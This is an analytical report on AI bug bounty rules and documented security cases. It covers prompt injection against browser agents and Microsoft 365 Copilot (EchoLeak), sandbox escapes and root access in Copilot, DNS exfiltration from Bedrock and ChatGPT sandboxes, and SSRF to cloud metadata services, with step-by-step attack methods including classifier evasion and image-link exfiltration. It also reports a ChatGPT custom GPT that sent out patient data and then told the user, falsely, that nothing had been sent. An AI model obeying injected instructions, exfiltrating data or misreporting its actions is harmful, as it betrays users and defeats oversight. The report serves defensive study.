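The Copilot reward table lists fourteen kinds of flaw, twelve of which come from ordinary software and web security. The other two are specific to AI. Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection, changes how a model responds to a particular request without altering the model itself. Inferential information disclosure means using a model's answers to work out something about its training data, its design or other people's inputs. Microsoft removed another kind, manipulation of a model during training, from the table in September 2025.

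A separate document sets the severity. In the version of November 2024, which the company has since revised, Microsoft rates the same technique in three ways, depending on the result:

- If an injection steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction from the victim, it is Critical.
- If the victim has to click at least once, it is Important.
- If the attacker only influences what the model writes, it is a content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately.

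This is the clearest treatment of prompt injection in any of the programmes, because it depends only on what happened to the victim, not on how the attack was worded. The bounty's exclusions make its decisions less predictable. One covers vulnerability patterns for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Every vendor of agents is looking for a broad mitigation for prompt injection, so Microsoft could use this exclusion to reject almost any report of it. Under another, researchers should report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI, whose security programme refuses most problems with the model.

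### Mozilla's 0DIN

The bounty programme 0DIN, for which Marco Figueroa writes, belongs to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It pays for flaws in products that other companies make, so it needs categories that fit many vendors at once. In April 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* divided flaws in applications by what the attacker manages to do:

- In a read violation, the application discloses data that it shouldn't, such as files, emails or another user's information.
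- In a write violation, it changes or deletes data without authorisation.
- In an execute violation, it runs commands or code, contacts machines that the attacker controls, or acts on third parties' systems.

The applications in scope included the AI browsers Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot, and several coding tools, such as Cursor and Windsurf. An attack that affects only the model's output belongs on a separate list for models.

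0DIN's *Program Scope* of June 2026 covered the theft of model weights, the injection of misleading material into a model's data, and the use of code or tools to escape a sandbox. It also covered ordinary jailbreaks, which the vendors' public programmes refuse, although for many models 0DIN would not pay for jailbreaks about illicit drugs. The scope included models from Amazon, Meta and xAI.

0DIN's categories are easy to apply because a researcher can usually tell whether she has read, changed or run something. They don't depend on whether the vendor considers the flaw a mistake in its code. 0DIN sorts products less neatly. It lists Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, among the models, and the categories for models fit a hijacked browser much less well than "read" or "execute" would.

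### The rules by where the action lands

The table compares the programmes across the five places where an agent's action can take effect. "No separate rule" means a report would have to qualify under a more general category.

| Place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft Copilot | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | Security programme, except code inside the Python sandbox | Covered as "infrastructure and code" | Covered by the AI programme or an older one, depending on the flaw | Covered, mostly under ordinary kinds of flaw | Sandbox escapes, for listed models |
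| User's accounts | Safety programme for hijacked agents, security programme for excess access | No rule on hijacked agents | Rogue actions and leaks of sensitive data | Covered if someone other than the attacker is the victim | Read and write violations, for listed applications |
| User's machine | Codex and Atlas are in the safety programme | Ways round Claude Code's permission prompt | No separate rule | Copilot in Windows and Edge | Execute violations, for listed applications |
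| Build pipeline | No separate rule | GitHub Actions flaws, usually as non-core | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Outsiders' systems | Other harmful agent actions, if the harm is material | Small reward if a third party fixes the flaw | Third-party websites excluded | Third-party flaws excluded unless they affect Copilot | Actions on third-party systems count as execute violations |

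The programmes are most alike in the first row and least alike in the last. Vendors have paid for flaws in their own servers for many years, and an AI product's servers are not very different. The last row covers both a researcher finding a flaw in somebody else's website and a vendor's agent doing something harmful to that website, which the rules tend to treat separately.

Most of the exclusions concern the first situation. As of February 2025, Google's general programme pays for flaws in web services owned by Google or another Alphabet company, and its *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude third-party websites. This is reasonable, since Google can't repair a site it doesn't own. But Google could change an agent that attacks the site, and the exclusion doesn't settle whether it would pay for a report about such an attack. OpenAI and 0DIN at least have categories that such a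 report could fit.

### One inbox, every programme

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find a restaurant's opening hours while signed in to webmail in the same browser. The restaurant's page contains hidden instructions to open the mail, summarise the inbox and send the summary to a stranger, and the agent follows them without asking. A researcher has reproduced this on her own accounts with default settings, and it works nearly every time.

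As in the hotel example, the agent used the user's own authority over the mailbox, and no software malfunctioned. Arguably, though, the browser or the agent's software should have required the user's approval before sending anything.

If the agent is OpenAI's Atlas, the safety programme clearly covers the case, because text from a third-party attacker hijacked the victim's agent and the agent leaked sensitive information. The security programme less clearly covers it, because the July 2024 rules require a verifiable effect on one of OpenAI's own services, and the mailbox may well belong to Google or Microsoft. Staff would probably move a report from the security programme to the safety programme.

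Anthropic's model safety programme clearly doesn't apply to Claude for Chrome, but it is unclear whether its public programme does. The public programme excludes "model content and responses", and a tool call that sends an email is, strictly speaking, a response from the model. But the three examples of this exclusion are jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, none of which is an attack on a user by somebody else. It is also unclear whether the ban on social engineering applies, because prompt injection resembles phishing aimed at a model, but the ban was surely written with human targets in mind.

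Anthropic accepts reports of commands that bypass Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests how a researcher could improve the odds of having a report about the browser agent accepted. If she could show that the agent should have asked for permission before sending, and that the page bypassed that prompt, she would be describing a flaw in code. Her case is much weaker if the agent was never meant to ask. She could still write to the address Anthropic provides for jailbreaks and "similar concerns", where the rules promise no payment.

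An attack on one of Google's own agents plainly qualifies, because the company's published example is nearly identical. Its category is less obvious. The attack leaks sensitive data through a summary, but it also sends a message, which changes the state of the victim's account. That would make it a rogue action, which might earn a higher reward. Google's panel has promised to pay the highest reward possible across its tables, so any doubt about the category should favour the researcher.

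The tier is harder to predict because the mail is in Gmail, a flagship product, but the agent is in a browser, and SecurityWeek lists no browser among the products in the top two tiers. If another company made the agent and only the mailbox is Google's, the report should presumably go to that company, since Gmail did what a signed-in user appeared to ask.

Copilot Mode in Edge is in scope for Microsoft's programme and the victim is someone other than the attacker, so the case should count as inference manipulation. The severity depends on what "user interaction" means for an agent. Microsoft contrasts attacks that need no clicks with attacks that need "one or more clicks". Here the user was using the product normally, typed a request about opening hours, and clicked on nothing that the attacker had prepared. This is a good argument for a Critical rating, but Microsoft wrote the classification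 before agents did much of people's browsing, and it doesn't cover whether normal use of an agent counts as user interaction.

All this assumes a personal account. If the inbox belonged to a company, the obvious programme was the one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it closed in March 2026. A report could now qualify only under the standard award policy, if at all.

Under **0DIN**'s rules, the case qualifies in Atlas, Comet and Copilot, because emails are one of its examples of read violations. It might even count as an execute violation, because the agent also acted on a third party's mail service. For Gemini in Workspace, however, 0DIN marks prompt injection as not applicable, so Google is the better place to report that version of the attack. For Claude for Chrome, 0DIN's nearest model category is the injection of harmful elements into data that the model consumes, which describes the hidden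 text reasonably well but doesn't cover the stolen mail.

A researcher who finds the flaw in Atlas could report it to OpenAI or 0DIN, but probably not to both. OpenAI requires researchers to keep the details confidential until it authorises their release, and SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the same rules as the security one.

Small changes to the attack can greatly change how the programmes treat it. If the page only makes the agent report the wrong opening hours, Microsoft treats the result as a content issue and Google's exclusion very likely applies, although 0DIN might accept it. If the researcher types the malicious instruction herself, there is no victim, so the vendors' programmes don't pay. If the agent writes the email but waits for the user to press "send", Microsoft's rating probably falls to Important. If the agent can open a different customer's inbox,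 the problem is an ordinary access-control flaw, which all the vendors' security programmes were designed to handle.

### Whether model behaviour can be a bug

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it argued that problems with a model are not discrete bugs, as TechTarget quoted at the time. OpenAI still made that argument in the programme's rules in July 2024, where it wrote that dealing with such problems often takes "substantial research and a broader approach".

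The argument for excluding jailbreaks is that a company gets less for its money than it does from an ordinary bug report. When somebody reports an ordinary bug, an engineer can find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to fix, and more training may stop one wording but leave many others that work just as well. This makes the usual rule of one bounty per underlying cause as hard to apply as it is for prompt injection. Jailbreak reports are still useful in bulk for research, which is why OpenAI collects them through its form.

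This is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to reject reports of hijacked agents, because the fix doesn't have to be in the model. In the inbox case, engineers could make the browser ask the user before the agent sends mail to an address the user has never written to. They could test that check and give the date it went live. The model would be just as easy to fool, but the stranger would no longer receive the summary unless the user approved it.

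Google's abuse programme also paid bounties for problems that have no complete fix. Google defined an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Such risks are "often inherent to product features", so the remedy is usually to limit exploitation at scale and leave the feature on. In Google's example, a technique for getting large numbers of fake Maps reviews past its detection systems qualified for a reward, but a report that one business had fake ratings did not.

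The same distinction applies to models. A single strange answer is like the one business with fake ratings, while a method that reliably hijacks agents is like the technique for beating the detection systems. Anthropic's model safety programme treats jailbreaks similarly, paying only for methods that work across a wide range of questions and judging them against a fixed set. The company can still tell better findings from worse ones, even though nobody expects one patch to end jailbreaking.

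For hijacked agents, OpenAI's 2026 safety programme requires the attack to be reliable and harmful, but does not require the cause to be a discrete bug. Flaws outside the listed categories, however, must have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps" to be considered for a reward, case by case. According to SecurityWeek, the highest rewards go to reports with clear recommended steps or mitigations.

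That is a lot to ask of an outsider. The researcher in the inbox case can see that the agent sent the email, but not the classifiers that failed to flag the page, the training meant to make the model resist such attacks, or the code that determines when the browser requests approval. She can suggest an approval prompt, but OpenAI's engineers are much better placed to judge whether it would work and how many legitimate requests it would interrupt.

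OpenAI's public safety programme still excludes jailbreaks, but the company runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. So it already offers rewards for finding model behaviour that has no direct fix, provided that it has chosen the subject beforehand and researchers have applied to take part. The remaining objection to a public jailbreak bounty is probably practical, because almost anybody can easily get a rude answer out of a chatbot and OpenAI staff would have to read all the reports.

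## Code that runs on the vendor's servers

With ordinary web software, an attacker who can run code on a company's server has usually already succeeded. AI products offer this ability to everyone. A user of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot can ask for a program and have it run in a data centre a few seconds later. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) therefore assumes that the agent can already execute code, and tests only whether it can escape its sandbox.

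### How a hosted sandbox works

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asks for a chart. The model writes a Python program to draw it, and OpenAI's system starts a container to run the program. A container is a group of processes with its own files and a restricted view of the machine. According to the security company Trend Micro, ChatGPT used Docker containers managed by Kubernetes, a common system for running many containers. A small web service inside the container receives the spreadsheet and the code from OpenAI's other servers. It passes the code to a Jupyter kernel, a process that runs Python piece by piece, and sends the results back.

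Microsoft's Copilot works similarly. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes a program in the container that waits for simple requests, each containing the code to run. The code saves any finished files to a shared folder, and Copilot gives the user a link to download them.

Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel. A program makes system calls to the kernel to open a file or a network connection, and a bug in how the kernel handles one of these calls can let the program escape its container. Google runs Gemini's Python sandbox on gVisor, the imitation Linux behind OpenAI's uname check. gVisor intercepts the program's system calls and handles them itself.

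Amazon runs its Bedrock code interpreter in small virtual machines called Firecracker microVMs. Each has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself give an attacker access to the host machine. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026), BeyondTrust praises this choice and criticises other vendors of hosted agents for weaker isolation.

Vendors also restrict network access. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) reports that Copilot's sandbox had no internet access, name lookups failed, and a local proxy refused every request.

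Some sandboxes still need outside data. Carta (2025), in *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*, describes a Gemini sandbox that blocked every outbound connection but could look up flights. The code inside wrote a structured message to a local channel, a service outside the sandbox called Google Flights, and the answer came back the same way. Google treats the code as untrusted and filters these calls outside the sandbox, where the code can't interfere with the checks.

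An attacker can escape such a sandbox in three ways: through a flaw in the isolation, a helper service that accepts whatever the sandbox sends it, or a network path that the vendor left open.

### Flaws in the isolation

Google listed a $100,000 reward for escaping Gemini's sandbox, and as far as Carta knew, nobody had managed it. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent found virtual machine flaws that allowed an escape.

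The vendor also has to install the fixes that other people write. On 30 May 2026, a Microsoft employee asked on the company's public forum why machines in one region of Azure Container Apps, a service that runs customers' containers, still had an old kernel. Rieder (2026), in *Container Apps nodes running outdated kernel (6.6.130.1-3)*, points out that the kernel had a known flaw that lets code escape its container, and that a fix had been available for more than three weeks. Copilot's sandbox runs on a version of the same service, but this doesn't show that Copilot's own machines were out of date.

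### Internal files in Gemini's sandbox

In 2024, Google invited Carta and another researcher, Justin Gardner, to a hacking event in Las Vegas and gave them early access to a new version of Gemini. A member of Google's security team suggested searching the sandbox for data that shouldn't be there, and the two researchers didn't try to break gVisor.

Gemini let users replace its Python code with their own, so Carta and Gardner wrote a program to list the files. It found a 579 MB program file, which was far too big to print at once, and they had no network connection to send it over. They printed it in 10 MB pieces and reassembled it on their own computer.

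The file contained whole folders of Google's source code, including the part that connects Gemini to services such as YouTube and Google Flights. Google's security team had approved this code for public exposure before launch, although the code contained a marker meant to detect copying, which suggested that Google wanted it kept secret.

The researchers then found that the same file included, without Google's approval, definitions of internal data formats, including the categories Google uses to classify user data and the structure of its login credentials. An automated build step had added them because it detected that the program might need them to enforce internal rules. The definitions contained no user data, but Google treats them as highly confidential. The event's organisers named Carta and Gardner its most valuable hackers, though Carta doesn't give a bounty amount for this bug.

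Carta and Gardner had permission to run code in Gemini's sandbox, and they did not escape from it. Google had made the mistake earlier, when it built the sandbox. A developer of OpenAI's Code Interpreter had defended that product's design by saying its container held nothing private. Google had reviewed Gemini's sandbox to make sure the same was true there, but one unnecessary build step put private material in it anyway. A vendor that relies on this defence has to check every new build.

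The pair also tried to run their code in a more privileged sandbox. The channel to Google's other services is active when Gemini starts a sandbox to answer a question, but not when the user presses the "run" button. They sometimes got access to the active channel by injecting instructions into Gemini's planning step. They hoped to use it to read files on Google's internal servers through a suspicious-looking function, but Google's staff found that the sandbox couldn't call that function.

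### Copilot's container and the service beneath it

Bernard, who works for the security company Eye Security, gained root access to Copilot's container in April 2025. Root is the Linux administrator account, which can normally read and change any file. A script running as root called a standard program every two seconds by name, without giving its location, so Linux searched a list of folders for it. Copilot's ordinary account could write to a folder that Linux searched before the one containing the real program. Bernard put a program of the same name there, and the script ran it as root.

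Bernard said this gained him "Absolutely nothing!" The root user's folder was empty, the logs held nothing of interest, and Microsoft had patched every known way out of the container. Microsoft rated the flaw moderate and pays only for important and critical ones, so Bernard received a public acknowledgement but no money.

Lahav, of the security company Rubrik, later became root in the same product through a different mistake, a startup script that the ordinary account could edit. Root access was again worthless at first, but it let Lahav watch the container's network traffic. The traffic showed that Copilot ran its code in Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a sandbox that anyone can rent. Lahav rented one and could then experiment without going through a chatbot.

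One local web service returned "not found" for every request Lahav tried by hand, but an automated search through millions of addresses found one that worked. The service stored configuration files under any name it received, without checking who had sent the request or whether the name was a path to another folder. Its responses also revealed whether a given file already existed. Lahav used this to find files that normally exist only on a cloud virtual machine, so the service had to be writing to the host beneath the container, and it was doing so as root. Further mistakes in how the service handled names let Lahav choose where a file went and most of its contents, which was enough to run commands on the host.

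Even then, Lahav couldn't reach other customers' containers. But Microsoft had blocked internet access only for the container, not for the host. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a Word document that made Copilot run the escape code when a victim uploaded the file. The code would connect to the attacker through the host, letting the attacker send prompts to the victim's Copilot, which had access to the victim's mail and files, and read the answers. Lahav recorded the demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaw and had to simulate the connection to the attacker, but the rest was real.

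Microsoft assigned the escape the identifier CVE-2026-32193 and paid $48,000. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity on the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The faulty service was part of Azure's general container software, so the flaw also affected customers who had never used Copilot.

### Name lookups from Amazon's sandbox

Before a program can connect to a website by name, it has to look up the site's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup eventually reaches a server controlled by the owner of the name. If code in a sandbox looks up an attacker's domain with a stolen word added to the front, the attacker's server receives the word, even if the firewall blocks everything except DNS lookups. The server's reply can carry a few characters back, so an attacker can slowly send commands and receive their output this way.

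In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust reported that the method worked in the code interpreter of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. The interpreter was in "Sandbox" mode, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". AWS asked for a full demonstration, and BeyondTrust built one in which a malicious spreadsheet let an outsider control the interpreter.

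How much the attacker could steal depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all of an account's file storage and all its stored passwords and keys. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same open path and argues that the name "sandbox" led customers to give the interpreter permissions they would not give one with internet access.

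AWS released a fix on 1 November 2025 and withdrew it within about two weeks. In December it decided to change the documentation rather than the behaviour. It gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust published the finding in March 2026, and AWS closed the path a month later.

ChatGPT's code container had the same weakness. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrates it with a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions) posing as a personal doctor. A user uploaded test results, and the GPT sent the patient's name and its own medical assessment to an outside server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered no. According to Check Point, the model treated its container as unable to send data out,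 so it didn't classify the lookups as a transfer.

OpenAI treated this as a flaw. It had already found the problem internally and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Aizen (2025), in *RCE & DNS Exfiltration in ChatGPT Canvas*, describes an earlier DNS leak from the same code sandbox and says that OpenAI dismissed the report. If Aizen is right and the cause was the same, the flaw went unfixed for about a year.

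### When an open path is a flaw

AWS argued publicly that the interpreter was "operating as expected". Sandbox mode lets code use S3, Amazon's file storage service, and a program has to look up S3's address before it can connect. That is a poor reason to allow lookups of a stranger's domain, and AWS's eventual fix blocks those while still allowing lookups of S3's own names. Sandbox mode had allowed far more lookups than S3 access required, which seems a better sign of a flaw than anything in the documentation.

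AWS's change to the documentation still helps, because customers who now read that Sandbox mode has "limited external network access" can choose a private network instead. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an automated test for companies that require a private network, marks interpreters in Sandbox mode as non-compliant. But a company that set up its agents relying on the old documentation stays exposed until somebody there notices the new wording.

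Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that after the DNS fix, code in Sandbox mode could still read from and write to S3 storage belonging to a different organisation. An attacker could leave commands in their own storage and collect the results there, which was far easier than using DNS. But Sonrai Security says this is "not a bedrock vulnerability", because S3 access is a documented feature. AWS can't know which storage each customer needs, and adding limits now could break legitimate work.

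I would put the emphasis elsewhere, since the attacker can steal the same data either way.

The cases differ because AWS could block lookups of strangers' domains without affecting anyone who used S3 as intended, but only the customer knows which storage is legitimate. Customers can list the permitted storage if they switch to a private network. Calling S3 access a feature is therefore defensible, as long as AWS makes clear that "access to S3" includes an attacker's storage.

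This defence doesn't apply to consumer products. Someone asking ChatGPT about test results can't choose a network mode or write a list of permitted addresses, so OpenAI has to close the path or ask the user before data is sent. Custom GPTs already had a way to ask. When one sends data to an outside service through its official "Actions" feature, the user sees the destination and the data and can refuse.

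Allowing only approved addresses doesn't always prevent data theft either, because an approved service can carry the stolen data, as in the theft of a user's files through Claude's code tool. A talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) described passing data between customers' ChatGPT sandboxes by triggering login lockouts on a package service that the sandboxes shared.

### Forged requests and the metadata service

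An attacker may not need the sandbox, because many AI products fetch web addresses that users supply, and the request comes from the vendor's server. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies the address of something she can't reach herself, such as a database on the vendor's internal network. If the server doesn't check the address, it sends the request and may return the response to her.

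The most valuable address is often that of the cloud metadata service. Cloud companies provide this service so that a program can learn about the machine it runs on and get temporary credentials without a developer storing a password there. Its fixed address works only from the machine itself, and older versions return the credentials in response to a plain web request. That is safe as long as only the vendor's own programs can send requests from the machine. With an SSRF flaw, an outsider can make the server request its own credentials and send them to her. She can then use them to do whatever the vendor has given the server permission to do.

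Jacob Krut, a security engineer, found a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT in 2025 while building a custom GPT. In the Actions feature, the GPT's creator enters the address of an outside service, and OpenAI didn't check these addresses properly. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Krut used the feature to query the metadata service of Microsoft's Azure cloud and obtain an access token for ChatGPT's identity there. Depending on its permissions, the token could have given access to part of the cloud infrastructure that OpenAI uses.

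OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it. It is unclear whether OpenAI paid Krut. OpenAI had been offering up to $100,000 for critical flaws since May 2025, but according to SecurityWeek, the highest reward listed publicly since then was $5,000 and the recent average was below $800.

Other AI products have had similar flaws. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how a flaw in Microsoft's tool for building assistants gave access to the metadata service and internal databases. NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers LibreChat, an open-source ChatGPT clone whose own Actions feature did not, by default, restrict which addresses it could contact.

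Cloud companies have made the metadata service harder to abuse. In AWS's newer version, a program must first obtain a session token through a different type of request, which an attacker usually can't send through a simple SSRF flaw. Unit 42 found that AgentCore didn't require this token. It considered the omission serious in the part of AgentCore that runs an agent's main program, where outsiders aren't supposed to run code. The omission mattered little in the code interpreter, because code running there can request the token itself. Since February 2026, AWS has required the token for all newly deployed agents.

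### Administrator rights and actual reach

| Case | What the researcher reached | Vendor's rating | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2025 (Bernard) | Root in a container with no network access | Moderate | None |
| Copilot, 2026 (Lahav) | Root on the host, which had internet access | CVSS 8.8 | $48,000 |
| Gemini, 2024 (Carta) | Confidential definitions of data formats | Not stated | Not stated |
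| Bedrock, 2025 (BeyondTrust) | A channel out of the sandbox, and any data the customer's role could read | CVSS 7.5 | $100 gift card |
| Custom GPTs, 2025 (SecurityWeek) | A token for ChatGPT's identity in Azure | High | Unclear |

Bernard gained full control of Copilot's container but could do nothing with it, because the container had no network access and held no secrets. Krut obtained a credential without running any code on OpenAI's servers, because the server behind custom GPTs could reach the metadata service and had an identity that other systems accepted. If a researcher reports only "I got root", the report therefore leaves out the most important facts, which are the networks and credentials the machine could use.

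The payments are a poor guide to how far an agent's actions reach. The two findings scored 7.5 and 8.8, both high severity under CVSS, but Microsoft paid 480 times the value of AWS's gift card. This is partly because BeyondTrust reported its finding through AWS's vulnerability disclosure programme, and such programmes generally don't promise money.

An attacker can also combine these flaws. The service that Lahav exploited accepted requests from anything that could reach it on the host's local network. An attacker could also have reached it through an SSRF flaw in an unrelated customer's web application, if that application ran on the same kind of machine with the relevant settings. One badly checked web address would then have been enough to run commands as root on the host, without any AI model.

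## Actions taken with the user's accounts

If a user has connected a mailbox to an agent, an attacker who can influence the agent can reach the mail through the user's own login, without breaking into a vendor's servers.

### The confused deputy

The standard name for this problem comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) that Tymshare kept in a system folder called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in the folder. Customers could also choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked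 the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy could not identify a faulty line of code. The code that saved the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare later granted the licence. Banning all file names in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to files there, and banning only the sensitive names would have meant changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate to the operating system which master's authority it was using for which file.

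Tymshare's fix let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

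An agent's actions are harder to attribute than the compiler's. The compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so a programmer could at least mark that write as the customer's. A model's tool call carries no record of which sentence in its input prompted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. That is good advice but hard to follow, because the request carries the user's token regardless of who prompted it.

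### A theft in which every access check passes

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail and sends replies. Suppose an attacker sends its user a spam message with instructions to collect private messages and mail them out. The access checks then go as follows:

1. The mail server accepts the spam, because anybody may write to the address.
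2. The user asks for a summary of unread mail. The agent requests the messages with the user's token, which is valid, and the spam enters the model's input with everything else.
3. The model outputs a call to search the rest of the inbox. The token covers searching.
4. The model outputs a call to send the results to a new address. The token covers sending, and the mail service has no list of people its user may not write to.
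5. The attacker's server accepts the message as it would any other.

When a user asks for a summary and the agent sends a message, the activity looks like an ordinary session to the mail service. The only sign of trouble is that the message doesn't match the request, which the mail service never received. Only the agent's own software had both. Changing the password afterwards doesn't help much, since nobody stole it.

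### Three conditions for theft, and a rule based on them

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together expose an agent's user to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Email-Bot gets all three from a single mailbox. GitHub's official MCP server also had all three, because it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

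Users can apply this test without knowing how models work, but it is difficult to spot every way an agent can send data out. An agent that can't send email may still load an image from a web address or offer the user a link, and either address can contain stolen text.

Meta built on Willison's idea in October 2025. Under its Rule of Two, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

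- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. A person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Developers could bring Email-Bot within the rule by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or letting it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft.

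### An agent that can also delete or buy

Suppose an AI office assistant reads emails from suppliers, tidies a shared folder and orders stationery on the company's card. It has no tool for sending email or opening web pages. A supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to delete last year's contracts, and the assistant deletes them.

Willison's conditions don't cover this, because they were meant only for data theft and no data leaves the company. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls this limit the one problem with his test. The Rule of Two does cover the deletion, because the assistant reads strangers' text, has access to company files and changes state when it deletes a file. It covers the purchases for the same reason. An order form may also have a box for delivery notes, through which data could leave the company, and a quick application of Willison's test could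 miss this. Meta's own example is a travel assistant, which has to ask for confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

The rule allows an agent that has A and C but not B to run unattended, even though such an agent can do harm. For example, an agent might maintain a public calendar of local events from submissions by strangers. It holds no private data, but a hostile submission could get it to delete every event. Willison had welcomed the rule before he noticed this gap. In the Hacker News discussion of his post, he pointed out that Meta's diagram marked the combination as "safe" and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity (simonw, 2025).

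Meta could reply that a calendar worth protecting is a sensitive system. That would answer the objection, but almost any agent that can change something important would then have B as well as C. The rule would forbid an agent that has read a stranger's text from acting unattended on anything that matters. This is much stricter than "pick two", though it is probably the right rule for deletions and purchases.

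An agent that can delete files can still do damage under another of Meta's suggestions, which is for the agent to browse the web first and then switch to internal systems with communication disabled. Any hostile text it read online is still in the model's input after the switch. The attacker can't use that text to get data out, but can use it to make the agent delete internal files, so the switch has to remove the deletion tools as well.

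### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adding relevant passages to the model's input. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but the emails they send to the employee are among those it searches. In January 2025 the security research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal whatever was in Copilot's input by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences.

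Copilot first had to retrieve the email. The researchers wrote a long message divided into sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section. Some part of the email was likely to look relevant whichever topic the employee asked about.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The researchers got past it with an email written as if to the human recipient, which never mentioned AI. The email asked for the most sensitive information available and said that, for compliance reasons, nobody should refer to the email, so Copilot did not cite it in its answer.

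Copilot couldn't send mail by itself, so to get the data out, the instructions told it to write a web address with the stolen text at the end. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only one of the notations for links in Markdown, the formatting language it writes in. The researchers used another, which puts the address at the bottom like a footnote. The victim would still have had to click a link, but when the same notation was used for an image, the browser contacted the address automatically.

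The browser had one more defence, a list of domains from which Copilot's page could load images. The researchers went through the list and found a Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams passed the stolen text to the attacker's server. A version that used SharePoint had worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

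"Zero-click" here means that the victim does not click on anything from the attacker. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the attacker's email, but asking such questions is a normal use of Copilot.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used the attack. The record from Spain's cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as command injection, a category that long predates language models.

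EchoLeak was new in that the victim didn't have to direct the assistant to a malicious page or file. Ravia goes too far in calling it the first practical attack on a language model application, since Willison lists data theft attacks on more than a dozen AI products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Aim Labs was also selling protection against attacks of this kind, though that doesn't weaken the technical account.

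Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected files, as in Hardy's compiler example. Copilot was entitled to read the employee's files, and the browser was entitled to contact Teams. But two of the defences that failed had ordinary software bugs. The link remover missed a notation for links, and a trusted service fetched anything it was asked to. Engineers could fix both without changing the model.

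Such reports continued after the repairs. In March 2026 Microsoft assigned a separate identifier to another "AI command injection" in the same product. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records a severity of 7.1 and Microsoft's rating of Important, and notes that the attack required user interaction. The rating fits Microsoft's practice of rating vulnerabilities lower when the victim has to do something.

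### Claude's code tool and the attacker's own account

In 2025 Anthropic let the sandbox where Claude runs code make some network connections. The default setting, "Package managers only", let code contact a short list of approved domains, mainly to install software. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, noticed that the first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's service for developers.

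That service accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose API key comes with the request. Rehberger explains in *Claude Pirate*, on Embrace The Red, that the sandbox didn't check that the key belonged to the person using Claude. An attacker could therefore supply their own key.

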